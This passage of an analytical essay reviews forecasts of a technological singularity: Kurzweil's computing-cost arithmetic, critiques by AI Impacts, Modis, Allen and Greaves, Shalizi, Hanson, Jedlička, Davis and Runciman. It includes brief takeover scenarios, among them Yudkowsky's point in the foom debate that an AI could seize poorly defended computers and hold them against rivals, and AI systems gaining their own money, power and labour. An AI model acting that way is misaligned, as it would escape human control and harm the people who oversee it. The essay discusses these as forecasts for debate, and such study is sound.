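| 24 months | 2045 | 2065 |

Changing the doubling time from one year to two delays the date by 22 years, more than twice the shift caused by a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the doublings stop too early, computers never reach the predicted level.

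Estimates of the brain's computing speed in the 2005 book vary by more than a factor of a thousand, though on Kurzweil's assumptions this range matters little. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, worked out how many computer instructions it takes to detect edges and motion as well as a small patch of the retina does. He then scaled up by weight to the whole brain and got about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Simulations of part of the cerebellum suggested 10¹⁵. Kurzweil settled on 10¹⁶ to reproduce what the brain does, but allowed 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's mind.

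None of this arithmetic covers software, which Kurzweil agreed was just as necessary. In the 2005 book he expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware by about 2020 and the software to take about a decade longer, which gives a date at the end of the 2020s. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, attributes this to two trends he saw in brain research. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never measures the progress of software in years or compares it with that of hardware. His estimate of a decade is therefore a guess, and the 2029 date is no more exact than that estimate.

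### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by comparing the computing capacity produced in a year with the capacity of all human brains. He estimated that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so a year's production would come to 10²⁶ calculations per second, which matches ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's production would be 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 because he thought the change would be profound by then.

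AI Impacts sees no reason to set the threshold at a billion times human intelligence. Machines that matched all of humanity in the early 2030s would presumably be disruptive already, so the figure makes more sense as an upper bound. Kurzweil also compares brains with the hardware made in one year, when he should count all the hardware in use. This matters less because computers last only a few years.

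The growth he needs after the early 2030s is a bigger difficulty. Getting from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between 2032 and 2045 takes 30 doublings, or one about every five months. Kurzweil thought special-purpose chips might reach 10²⁰ by the early 2030s, which would leave 20 doublings, or one about every eight months. But *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) gives the actual doubling time as about sixteen months. At that pace, 20 doublings take 27 years and 30 take 40, so production would pass a billion times human capacity in about 2059 or 2072.

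He writes in the same book that the singularity is on schedule, but he has changed his description of it, which makes the date easier to keep. He now describes it as the expansion of people's own minds "many millions-fold" through a direct connection to computers, still in 2045.

### A singularity without a break

Kurzweil's singularity is a stretch of a growth curve that began long before computers, whereas Good's intelligence explosion starts when somebody builds a particular machine. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth stays finite throughout. He expects it to look like a break to people as they are now because they will be unable to keep up. In his 2024 book, he says people entered the steep part of the curve in the early 2020s, though an exponential curve has no real "knee" where it turns steep.

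Kurzweil thinks people can keep up by merging with the machines. He expects them to connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, so that AI becomes an extension of its users instead of a competitor. In an extract from his 2005 book, published in The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity is Near*, he promises that people will overcome the limits of their bodies and live as long as they want. Vinge thought nobody could see past the horizon, but Kurzweil's view implies that only people who choose not to merge will be unable to see past it. Close links between people and computers were one of Vinge's four routes, but for Kurzweil they are the main one.

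Kurzweil's account still includes Good's loop. Asked to define the singularity in *So what is the singularity?*, he calls the merger "just the precursor". He says non-biological intelligence will then redesign itself faster and faster, until unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress. This makes it harder to tell whether the 2045 date refers to a change in people or in machines.

Kurzweil is as committed as Vinge to the claim that society does not set the pace, but he argues from the smoothness of his curves rather than from rivalry. He noted in 2001 that every point on them stands for "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", yet the curves are smooth. The details of history seem to cancel out, as the movements of single molecules do in a gas. But we would also expect smooth curves if the industry had planned to meet the trend. Kurzweil attributes this explanation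 to Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, who called Moore's law a set of industry expectations and goals. Kurzweil replies that the trend is older than the chip industry. This is true, but the early part of his chart rests on few machines, and the doubling was much slower then.

### Modis on milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil also claims that progress in general is accelerating. In 2001 he thought its rate was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Adding up ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times that rate gives roughly this figure. But nobody can measure years of progress the way they can measure how many calculations a dollar buys. Kurzweil uses milestones instead, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and shows that the gaps between them shrink.

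Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had worked on the same kind of data in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), which collects thirteen lists of milestones in the history of the universe. He assumed that the milestones were equally important and measured the pace of change by the gaps between them. The assumption is hard to defend, because somebody has to decide what counts as one milestone. Kurzweil spreads his early examples, sharp edges, fire and the wheel, over tens of thousands of years, but gives the Web its own entry after about ten years. A historian in the year 5000 might count the telegraph, the telephone and the Web as one milestone.

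Kurzweil replied in the 2005 book by plotting fifteen lists of milestones from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and showing that they all had the same trend. This answers the charge that he picked the milestones to suit himself, but it is less effective against a bias that all the compilers share, such as knowing more about recent events than distant ones. The 2029 and 2045 dates depend on the curve for computing per dollar, which doesn't have this problem.

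Modis also objected to the shape of the curve. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to his milestones and preferred the S-curve, on which the pace of change had already reached its maximum and would decline. The standard S-curve, the logistic curve, has a percentage growth rate proportional to 1 − x/L, where x is the present size and L is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, this rate is still 99% of what it was at the start, and at 10% it is 90%. Someone with slightly noisy data from this part of the curve could easily mistake it for an exponential, and would not know where the ceiling was.

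Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but replies that a new one has always taken over. He counts four such changes in the history of computing, which is a small sample. He also accepts that there is a final limit, but puts it very far away. His 2005 book estimates that a kilogram of matter could perform 10⁴² calculations per second without getting hot. Reaching that from 10¹⁷ would take 83 doublings, or about 110 years at sixteen months each. His argument deals with physical limits well enough, but not with the cost of the next factory or Vinge's scenario in which customers stop buying.

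The figures since 2001 partly support Modis. Kurzweil's 2024 book reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. His 2001 curve implies an increase of about 220,000 times over the same period. The two measures may not match exactly, but they differ by a factor of about 20, which is a large gap. The reported increase also amounts to a doubling every sixteen months, slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. Growth has therefore fallen short of the double exponential so far, but ordinary exponential growth continued for those eighteen years without levelling off. AI still advanced quickly, partly because companies spent more. Kurzweil writes that corporate investment in AI reached $189 billion in 2022, thirteen times as much as a decade earlier.

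### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized the part of the forecast that is not based on a curve. Their article *The Singularity Isn't Near* appeared in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, just before that year's Singularity Summit in New York, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they supposed that a singularity might occur some day but would be "a very long time coming".

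AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, some way of duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. On this argument, the scientific understanding is unlikely to come by 2045, because researchers have barely begun and would need to speed up enormously.

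They expected no such speed-up because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. This contradicts the second equation of Kurzweil's model. If knowledge grows in proportion to its own square root, for example, a fourfold increase in knowledge only doubles the pace of discovery. Knowledge then grows as the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress never stops, but it doesn't explode either, and the error in a forecast of exponential growth would increase every year.

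Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He mainly argued that Allen and Greaves had overestimated how much there is to understand. The brain's design has to fit into the genome, which he thought would compress to about 50 million bytes, with about half of that for the brain. He argued that the brain reaches its far greater complexity by repeating the same patterns many times, so researchers need to work out the patterns but not the individual connections. He had made a similar argument in 2001, when he put the brain's initial design at about 100 million bytes, the size of Microsoft Word.

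The genome is a weaker guide than this suggests, because it is useful only inside a living cell that already has the machinery to read it. Kurzweil himself wrote in 2001 that a brain's complexity increases more than ten million times as a person interacts with the world. A short program might therefore be enough to start with, but it would still have to learn most of what an adult knows.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, gave the simpler answer that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand, so the singularity need not wait for understanding. This is a fair reply to anyone who insists that a theory of the brain must come first. But Allen and Greaves had listed duplication as a separate route, so Cannon needed to show that good enough scanners would arrive in time.

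### What learning machines changed

Researchers eventually got a long way by the third route, building something from scratch, which neither side of the exchange had relied on. In a neural network, a program gradually adjusts a very large number of parameters to reduce the errors in the network's output. Better hardware and plentiful data made this practical on a large scale. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes how such networks could learn to handle language, complex images and behaviour in unpredictable surroundings, which older methods had struggled with. He also calls the internal structure of these systems totally incomprehensible. That is a serious complaint about safety, but it also weakens Allen's argument, because if nobody understands how the networks do it, detailed understanding was not necessary to get this far.

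The complexity brake does describe the older kind of AI, in which people wrote the rules by hand. Kurzweil agrees in the 2024 book, where he calls it the "complexity ceiling". MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that recommended treatments for infections, did as well as or better than the doctors in a 1979 evaluation. But correcting one mistake in a system like this tended to cause three others. The rules interact, and n rules can combine in 2ⁿ − 1 ways, which is 3 for two rules and more than a million for twenty. Systems that learn avoid the ceiling because nobody has to foresee the combinations.

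Kurzweil was right that cheap computation would make machines more capable, but wrong about much of how it would happen. In 2001 he thought that copying the brain's design was the most compelling way to get the software, and that robots the size of blood cells would be scanning brains from the inside by about 2030. Neural networks borrow a general idea from biology, but Erden thinks even the comparison between their units and real neurons is questionable. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing speed has also turned out to be a poor guide to timing. By his own figures, a virtual machine that anyone could rent from Google in 2023 performed about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, some 1,300 times his 2001 estimate for a brain, but what it could do depended entirely on the program it ran.

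Software still has no curve of its own, so AI Impacts' objection to the 2029 date stands even if the date turns out to be right. Some critics now point to particular missing abilities. Erden's main example is that a network trained on a new task loses what it learned before, unless its trainers show it the old material again. A chatbot can adapt during a conversation, but its parameters stay the same. This may be a deep limit or an engineering problem, and sceptics have a poor record of telling the two apart. Kurzweil recalls that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, thought machines were at least two decades from describing the content of an image. The next month, Google presented a system that could do it.

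Allen and Greaves have a stronger case against the other half of Kurzweil's forecast, in which layers of artificial neurons work together with a living neocortex. A computer can pass the Turing test without anyone understanding the brain, but linking artificial neurons to a neocortex is harder to do without that understanding. Researchers may be able to train software to interpret the brain's signals, as they trained it to handle language. They would still have to implant hardware in people's heads and test its safety over years, and cheaper computation does little to shorten clinical trials.

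## Critics who see a long social change instead of a machine's arrival

Allen, Greaves and Modis disagreed with Kurzweil about how fast technology would improve. Other critics think it is a mistake to wait for a machine. They see the great change as a shift in how whole societies live and work. This shift takes generations and has no identifiable starting date, and much of it may already have happened.

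### The singularity that ended in 1918

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that the singularity has already happened. He identified it with the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and wrote that "It was over by the close of 1918." A "past light-cone" is the physics term for the part of the past that can have affected the present. His blog post, only a few hundred words long, lists six things that believers expect of the singularity and marks each with "Check". Shalizi described the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion".

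The list is a fair test only if it matches what believers mean by "singularity." In Vinge's definition, technology creates minds greater than human minds, and people then have to discard their old models of how the world works.

Shalizi's first item is that technology grew exponentially but unpredictably, so even geniuses failed when they tried to extrapolate far ahead. This fits the second half of Vinge's definition well. Vinge's evidence was that writers of technically careful science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set galactic empires safely beyond it, but now even interplanetary ones were out of reach. But a novelist in 1800 who tried to describe 1900 faced a wall too, so such a wall isn't enough to distinguish artificial intelligence from steam power.

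Shalizi also points to a disorienting transformation of human life, including its ecology, mentality and social organisation. The economist Brad DeLong, who takes up Shalizi's claim, writes that our ancestors would hardly recognise the rhythm of work even in the oldest professions. Vinge expected a larger change, comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, whereas industrialisation happened within one species.

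The item about the end of old constraints of space and time presumably refers to railways, steamships and the telegraph. It describes the nineteenth century accurately, but it gives little support to either side because Vinge's definition doesn't mention distance.

Shalizi then claims that people embraced a fusion of humanity and machines. Vinge also had a fusion in mind, but one so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. A mill hand who kept pace with a power loom was tied to a machine, but the loom added speed and strength, and its designers had already done the thinking.

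The fifth item is industrial society's creation of vast, inhuman systems that process information and control people, namely the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy, public and private. Shalizi says they treat everyone "like straw dogs", including the people who staff them. These systems resemble Vinge's network that wakes up together with its users. Shalizi returned to the idea in 2026 with the political scientist Henry Farrell. But Shalizi also says that these systems "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", only ceaselessly calculating, so by his own description they don't meet the first half of Vinge's definition.

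Last, Shalizi says these systems have an implacable drive to expand, choosing "drive" because "purpose" sounded too human. In Vinge, the counterpart is a runaway process in which machines build better machines, but expansion is not the same as improvement. A ministry that takes over another province grows without getting better at designing ministries. The industrial revolution did contain a loop of improvement, since machine tools helped make better machine tools, but people designed every step.

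Shalizi ends by asking why science fiction keeps putting the singularity in the future. He suggests that people understand an age only when it is nearly over, and that the writers are imagining events they have partly seen. *Vico's Singularity*, a later essay, similarly argues that current debates about AI are minor additions to the confusion that the industrial revolution caused, and that people fill a world they cannot understand with gods and demons.

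Shalizi gives no reason for choosing 1918. DeLong divides the change into two stages, one from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and one from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns for later life, so his end date is 92 years after Shalizi's. Both scholars are sympathetic to the idea and had the historical record to work from, yet they differ this much about a past singularity. A prediction that names a single year for a future one therefore deserves little trust.

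### Minds or arrangements

Both sides agree that industrialisation was an enormous change. Defenders of the singularity as a technological event reply that it did not involve superhuman intellect, which Vinge called the essence of the singularity. Humans were the cleverest agents on Earth in 1750 and still were in 1918. They ran the factories and the ministries, and when conditions became intolerable they could strike, vote or rewrite the law.

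Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at control. He reviews the largest upheavals he can find, from the invention of writing in about 3200 BC to the printing press, the Black Death, nuclear weapons and the Internet. He concludes that none was a true singularity, because people eventually governed each of them through new norms and institutions. The industrial revolution broke old limits on growth, but it came in waves and was constrained by politics and resources.

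This argument is hard to use against Shalizi, because the institutions that Makrehchi credits with restoring control are often the same bureaucracies that Shalizi blames for its loss. Anyone who thinks people lost control to impersonal systems in the nineteenth century will not be reassured by the addition of more such systems.

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, reject Vinge's emphasis on superior minds. They see society as a network of people, machines and organisations, shaped mostly by how its members interact, and write that "the specific characteristics of future agents do not matter". They replace Good's intelligence explosion with an "intelligence expansion" that began with toolmaking about 2.5 million years ago, and they explain it as a feedback loop. Early farmers knew a little about plants and animals, so they could settle. Settlements needed storage, shelter and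 ways of dealing with strangers, and solving those problems produced more knowledge, which people used to change their surroundings again.

The loop is plausible, but an account that covers 2.5 million years of change rules out very little. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim about agents, because toolmaking humans were a new kind of agent, and in this account their appearance started the process.

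Part of the argument with Shalizi is over what "singularity" means. He has a good case if it means a horizon for prediction, but not if it means a superhuman mind. The rest of the disagreement is over whether a break in history requires more intelligent agents or only new arrangements among existing ones. People born in 1900 had much the same brains as people born in 1700, yet the economy was growing many times faster in 1900. So a very large break is possible without any increase in individual intelligence, though such an increase might also cause one.

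Shalizi's argument therefore weakens the idea that the singularity would be unique more than the idea that it is possible. To defend its uniqueness, someone would have to show how superhuman machines would differ from markets and ministries. The best candidate is that markets and ministries run on human beings, who can refuse orders or resign. Shalizi's comparison will hold up well if AI systems go on needing people in the same way, but not if they can find their own money, power and labour.

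### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, partly agrees with both camps. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he calls the industrial revolution "an event worthy of the name 'singularity'" and applies the same term to the rise of farming. He also expects machines to cause another singularity.

Hanson's argument starts from a history of world product, the value of everything people produce. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product going back to 2 million BC. He found that a few periods of steady exponential growth described them well, with a transition to a much faster rate between each period and the next. He named these periods, or growth modes, hunting, farming and industry.

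He tried two ways of joining the modes. The simpler one adds the exponentials together. The other, which he prefers, combines an old mode x with a new mode y by the formula

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula. Here, a measures how far the new way of living replaces the old one rather than working alongside it. When a is 1, the formula adds x and y. When a is large, the result is close to the larger of x and y, so the economy switches abruptly. As a shrinks towards zero, the switch becomes more gradual.

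| Mode | Doubling time, preferred model | Becomes dominant | Doubling time, simple sum | Becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | – | – | 58 years | AD 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 15 years | AD 1903 |

The unnamed mode has no obvious meaning. Hanson thinks it appears only because a simple sum can't otherwise reproduce such a slow industrial revolution. In the preferred model, the parameter *a* is 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for the same land and workers, but only 0.094 for industry, which developed together with farming.

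Those two numbers make a large difference. The combined economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the old and new rates, and the weight on the new rate rises as its mode takes over. For farming, that weight takes about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90%, less than three doublings of the farming economy. For industry, it takes about 430 years, from around 1800 to the 2230s, which is 68 doublings at the new rate. Hanson's preferred model therefore has no clear industrial threshold. Its official date, 2020, is the midpoint of this long transition and comes a century after Shalizi's singularity was over.

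Hanson estimated how fast a future mode would grow by assuming that the next speed-up would resemble earlier ones. On that assumption, the preferred model gives a doubling time of about two weeks, while the simple sum gives anything from under three weeks to four years. In *IEEE Spectrum* he wrote that an economy now doubling every 15 years would speed up between 60 and 250 times and double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. His range works only if he started from the preferred model's underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, not the 15 years he mentions.

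The date is even less certain. Industry has already grown through more doublings than hunting or farming did, so under the preferred model the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson got a later date, 2072, by using the number of times the largest animal brains doubled in size before humans appeared, about 16. It is unclear why economies would follow the same pattern as brains. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) used a different argument and put the transition roughly a century and a half away.

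Hanson also tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and projecting the next hundred years. The simple sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold, and the preferred model predicted only 22-fold. The actual growth was 37-fold. The first result counts against Shalizi's claim that industrialisation made long-term extrapolation impossible, although nobody could have predicted aeroplanes or antibiotics from a forecast of total output. Hanson also chose the shape of his curves a century later, knowing what had happened.

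### Why Hanson expects change across the whole economy

Hanson thinks no single clever device could produce a new growth mode. Improving one part of a large system brings smaller and smaller gains to the whole, and each industry is a small part of a modern economy. Even a radical advance in nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing capital cheaper, at a time when manufacturing was less than a tenth of American output. Wages, however, account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace human workers in general would affect every industry at once.

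He pictures human tasks as a landscape and machines as a rising sea. As machines get cheaper, the water covers more tasks. Workers in those tasks lose out, but the tasks still above water often become more valuable, as car design did when factories began to mass-produce cars. For a long time the gains have outweighed the losses. If the sea reached a wide plateau, where machines were nearly as good as people at a vast number of jobs, a slight further rise would flood most of it.

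Hanson's favoured machine is a computer copy of a human brain, which could be built without a theory of intelligence. Growth would then speed up because factories could make workers faster than parents can raise them. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing, and a bigger computer industry would attract more innovation. Hanson stresses that human-level machines would be enough, whereas Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential.

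His position therefore doesn't fit neatly on either side. He accepts that a technology is the cause and that growth would change quickly once the new mode took hold. But the change he describes works through wages, property, prices and factories, and he says most improvements come from people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories. The outcome would depend heavily on how quickly firms and households adopt a new technology.

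### What the long-run data can bear

There is very little evidence for steady growth in the hunting era. Hanson replaced older guesses about the period with two population estimates, about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The researchers he relied on said they could not reject exponential growth over that period, which is a much weaker claim than having observed it. The rest of his early series comes from DeLong, who estimated output from population because consumption per person had long been roughly constant. For most of the record, then, "world product" essentially measures population. David Roodman, who modelled the same history for Open Philanthropy in 2020, asks how anyone knows how many people were alive.

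The choice of curve is also open to doubt. *A note on historical economic growth*, an essay on this kind of modelling, says that growth has undoubtedly been far faster since the industrial revolution than before, but that it could have accelerated continuously instead of jumping to a new mode. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) offers no considered view, but its very crude graph of output against doubling time shows the industrial revolution almost perfectly on trend.

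Continuous acceleration would mean hyperbolic growth, and past hyperbolic fits have predicted badly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, the date in their article's title. Population growth has slowed since. Hanson's own best hyperbola for world product reached infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, against less than 2% for his growth modes. The closer fit favours growth modes, though his models also have more parameters to adjust.

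The data support the claim that growth has sped up enormously at least once, but they are too thin to support a doubling time of two weeks, which comes from three or four speed-ups, one of them in the size of animal brains. At that pace output would double 26 times in a year and grow about 67-million-fold, so physical limits would matter almost immediately. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode of growth within a century.

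### Could one project pull ahead?

The singularity would happen at a specific place and time if a single laboratory could improve its machines until it outproduced everyone else, but if its gains leaked to competitors, the change would spread through the economy as farming and industry did. Hanson debated these possibilities in late 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute later published their blog posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.

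Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that can improve one another and keeps the improvements to itself. When its costs are low enough, it suddenly expands and dominates most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then described the real person who had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed that a team use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. His team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, decades before most people had heard of them, but it did not take over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, not just a few key ideas, and that these insights usually come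 from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky's precedent was the human brain, which gave one species control of the planet. He thought farming and industry were the wrong comparison. He accepted Hanson's list of what makes one competitor pull far ahead, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, or early wins that make later wins easier. But he added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. He also pointed out that an AI that seized poorly defended computers could then defend them against rivals.

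Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AI systems would gain more from early success than human teams with good tools. He put most weight on whether innovations leak to rivals. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but the winners' lead was much smaller in farming and industry because others could see what worked and copy it.

Engelbart's case is a good warning to anyone who expects rapid self-improvement merely because tools improve tools. It is a weaker argument against Yudkowsky, because Engelbart's machines never designed anything. His engineers did the thinking, and faster ways of writing and sharing documents barely sped that up. A machine that did the designing would remove this delay, but it might still need the small insights that come from wide use. If so, Hanson's objection would apply to it almost entirely.

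### When people act before the machine arrives

Shalizi puts the social break before today's machines, and Hanson expects it to come with the machines. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks it could come just before them, because people expect them. He calls the arrival of the decisive AI technology the technological singularity. He calls the break in society that people cause by anticipating that arrival, whether or not it happens, the social singularity.

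His model is the bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People act on their interpretation of a situation, and their actions then change it. Forecasts of AI could likewise help bring about what they predict, or help prevent it. Some have suggested that chipmakers kept Moore's law going by planning to meet it, which would make it a self-fulfilling prophecy. A prediction of superhuman machines might instead defeat itself by frightening people into stopping them.

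For fear to lead to that result, people have to agree on what is happening and who is responsible, then organise, and then win enough power to change what companies build or what governments allow. Jedlička sees early signs in hunger strikes, attempts to spoil training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. He thinks today's threatened workers may organise better than earlier ones because many are highly skilled. He also imagines an opposing bloc of people whose jobs and savings depend on the AI industry.

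Jedlička challenges the claim that society only reacts. He complains that forecasters often assume people won't resist, and cites one model of self-improving AI built on the assumption of "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. He makes the same complaint about accounts in which people gradually lose power, which he says describe a society sliding into disaster while hardly anybody resists.

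Jedlička is right that this is a strange omission, but his examples don't show that resistance succeeds. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, but he grants that the direct effects were often short-lived. He defines the social singularity as a reaction strong enough to redirect the technology, so these revolts would not qualify. He also gives no way to tell in advance which movements will.

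Vinge's argument about rivalry raises a further difficulty. Jedlička expects the United States, Europe and China to respond very differently because their laws and economies differ. If so, strong opposition in one of them might only move the work to another. To prevent the singularity, resistance would have to succeed everywhere that could build the machines, or the countries concerned would have to agree to stop. Jedlička does not claim that either is likely. He accepts that the machines may arrive anyway after people have ignored every warning, and he offers his account to widen the range of scenarios, not as a prediction.

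### Ideology and faith

Some critics focus on why people believe in the singularity more than on whether it will happen. Davis (2021) argues in *Whose Singularity?* that the belief serves the companies that promote it. He criticizes technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society must adapt, and finds it in both hopeful and fearful forecasts. He says that people always develop technologies for particular purposes, and that talk of an inevitable singularity hides whose purposes they are.

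Davis thinks the deepest motive is a wish to escape death, and points to Google's creation of a company to "solve" it. The firms that pursue general AI also own many of the phones and platforms people need to work, shop and keep in touch. He concludes that the singularity would let corporations claim authority above any state's, and let the people who run them keep it forever.

Davis is right to ask whose purposes AI serves, since forecasters who treat the technology as a force of nature tend not to. His account of motives is much weaker. He defines the singularity as a total merger of humans and machines, which fits Kurzweil's view but not that of Good, who came to expect human extinction, or Vinge, who feared it. He also compares futurists to Harold Camping, the preacher who predicted that the world would end on 21 May 2011 and moved the date to October when nothing happened. Many AI forecasters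 have moved their dates, but Kurzweil has not. Davis relied on what AI could not do in 2021, including understanding language, so that part of his case has become less convincing.

The comparison with religion has a longer history. Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces the hope of uploading minds into machines to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world, and notes that other approaches to robots are common in Japan. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) find no support for the singularity in reason or experience. They conclude that its believers are fideists, people who hold a belief on faith alone, and doubt that anyone should take them seriously.

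A reader in the online discussion *[LINK] Charlie Stross* argued that if the Bringsjords have reasons to think the singularity improbable, they should present them, because calling the believers fideists adds nothing to those reasons. Another participant noted that the paper promises to debunk arguments for the singularity. People who offer arguments, even bad ones, are not relying on faith alone. Chalmers, for example, listed his premises and identified the assumption on which they most depend.

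Geraci may be right about where the hope of uploading comes from, and uploading may still be possible. Many people have wanted to fly for religious reasons, and human flight turned out to be possible. The origin of a belief does matter when people offer its popularity as evidence. If executives would announce the singularity whatever the evidence, because it attracts investors or makes death less frightening, their announcements are weak evidence that it is coming. The same caution applies to critics with a professional interest in discrediting the industry's claims. It doesn't apply to Chalmers's premises, which anyone can examine without knowing what he hoped for.

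## States, firms and bureaucracies as a more modest comparison

People handed many of their decisions to organisations long before they could hand them to computers. A tax office works out what each household owes from written rules, and it continues to do so as its staff change. Several writers think such organisations are the best available guide to what thinking machines will do to society. Vinge compared the arrival of such machines to the rise of humans over other animals. The comparison with organisations is more modest because it requires neither a mind above the human level nor a date for its arrival.

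Institutional automation can mean that an organisation decides by rule, so that the answer doesn't depend on who is at the desk. States and firms have done this for centuries with paper, training and supervision. It can also mean that software takes over the work of the people at the desks. A ministry that strictly follows its rulebook is highly automated in the first sense even if it owns no computer. A family business may have automated its accounts with software while the owner still decides everything on a whim.

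### Runciman's first singularity

In *The Handover* (2023), Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, dates the modern state from the seventeenth century and the modern corporation from the eighteenth and nineteenth. He argues that together they changed human life as much as futurists expect AI to change it. Economies that had barely grown for millennia began to grow quickly, life expectancy more than doubled, and education and leisure spread well beyond the elite. He calls this "the First Singularity", which would make any singularity brought by AI the second. Shalizi had already placed the singularity in the industrial age, but he mostly listed its effects, while Runciman is more interested in what states and corporations are.

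Runciman argues that modern states and firms are artificial agents, which people built to do things that no person could do alone. There were large organisations earlier too. The Catholic Church has lasted two thousand years, and Rome ruled much of the known world. Runciman thinks the modern kind differs mainly in that people can copy it. Denmark and South Korea are both prosperous modern states, though they have little else in common. He infers that there is a blueprint, and that organisations built on it can work "regardless of the people and places they have to work with".

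Runciman starts from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) described the state as an artificial man, a machine with moving parts like a watch. The historian George Dyson has read Hobbes as a forerunner of AI, with the state as a kind of distributed brain. Runciman rejects this reading. Hobbes wrote in the aftermath of civil war and thought that groups were usually stupider than their members, so the state had to function whether a clever king or a foolish one was in charge. Its advantage over individuals was the power to act, because it could put the strength of many people behind one decision. Runciman calls this "superagency" and distinguishes it from superintelligence.

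This more modest comparison avoids the problem Shalizi's comparison had with Vinge's definition, because it doesn't require a ministry to be more intelligent than a human being. It also leaves little of the technological-event framing. The cause is a form of organisation that took about three centuries to spread, and people had to fight, legislate and invest to spread it.

Runciman is cautious about how much of the transformation states and corporations explain. He says they "facilitated" it, and mentions rival explanations, including the scientific revolution, capitalism and luck. Many poor countries have ministries and company laws much like Denmark's, so the blueprint can't be sufficient. His remark that these institutions work regardless of the people in them is too strong. A ministry can replace any one official, and over forty years it replaces all of them, but it can't function without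 staff.

States and corporations also built the AI industry, and Runciman expects their dealings with AI to decide what happens to everyone else. They may compete for control of the machines. He also raises the possibility that they will cooperate with each other and with AI systems, leaving people out. Kirkus Reviews concludes from the book that AI is unlikely to dominate the world without help from the governments and corporations that already hold so much power.

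### Corporations as slow AI

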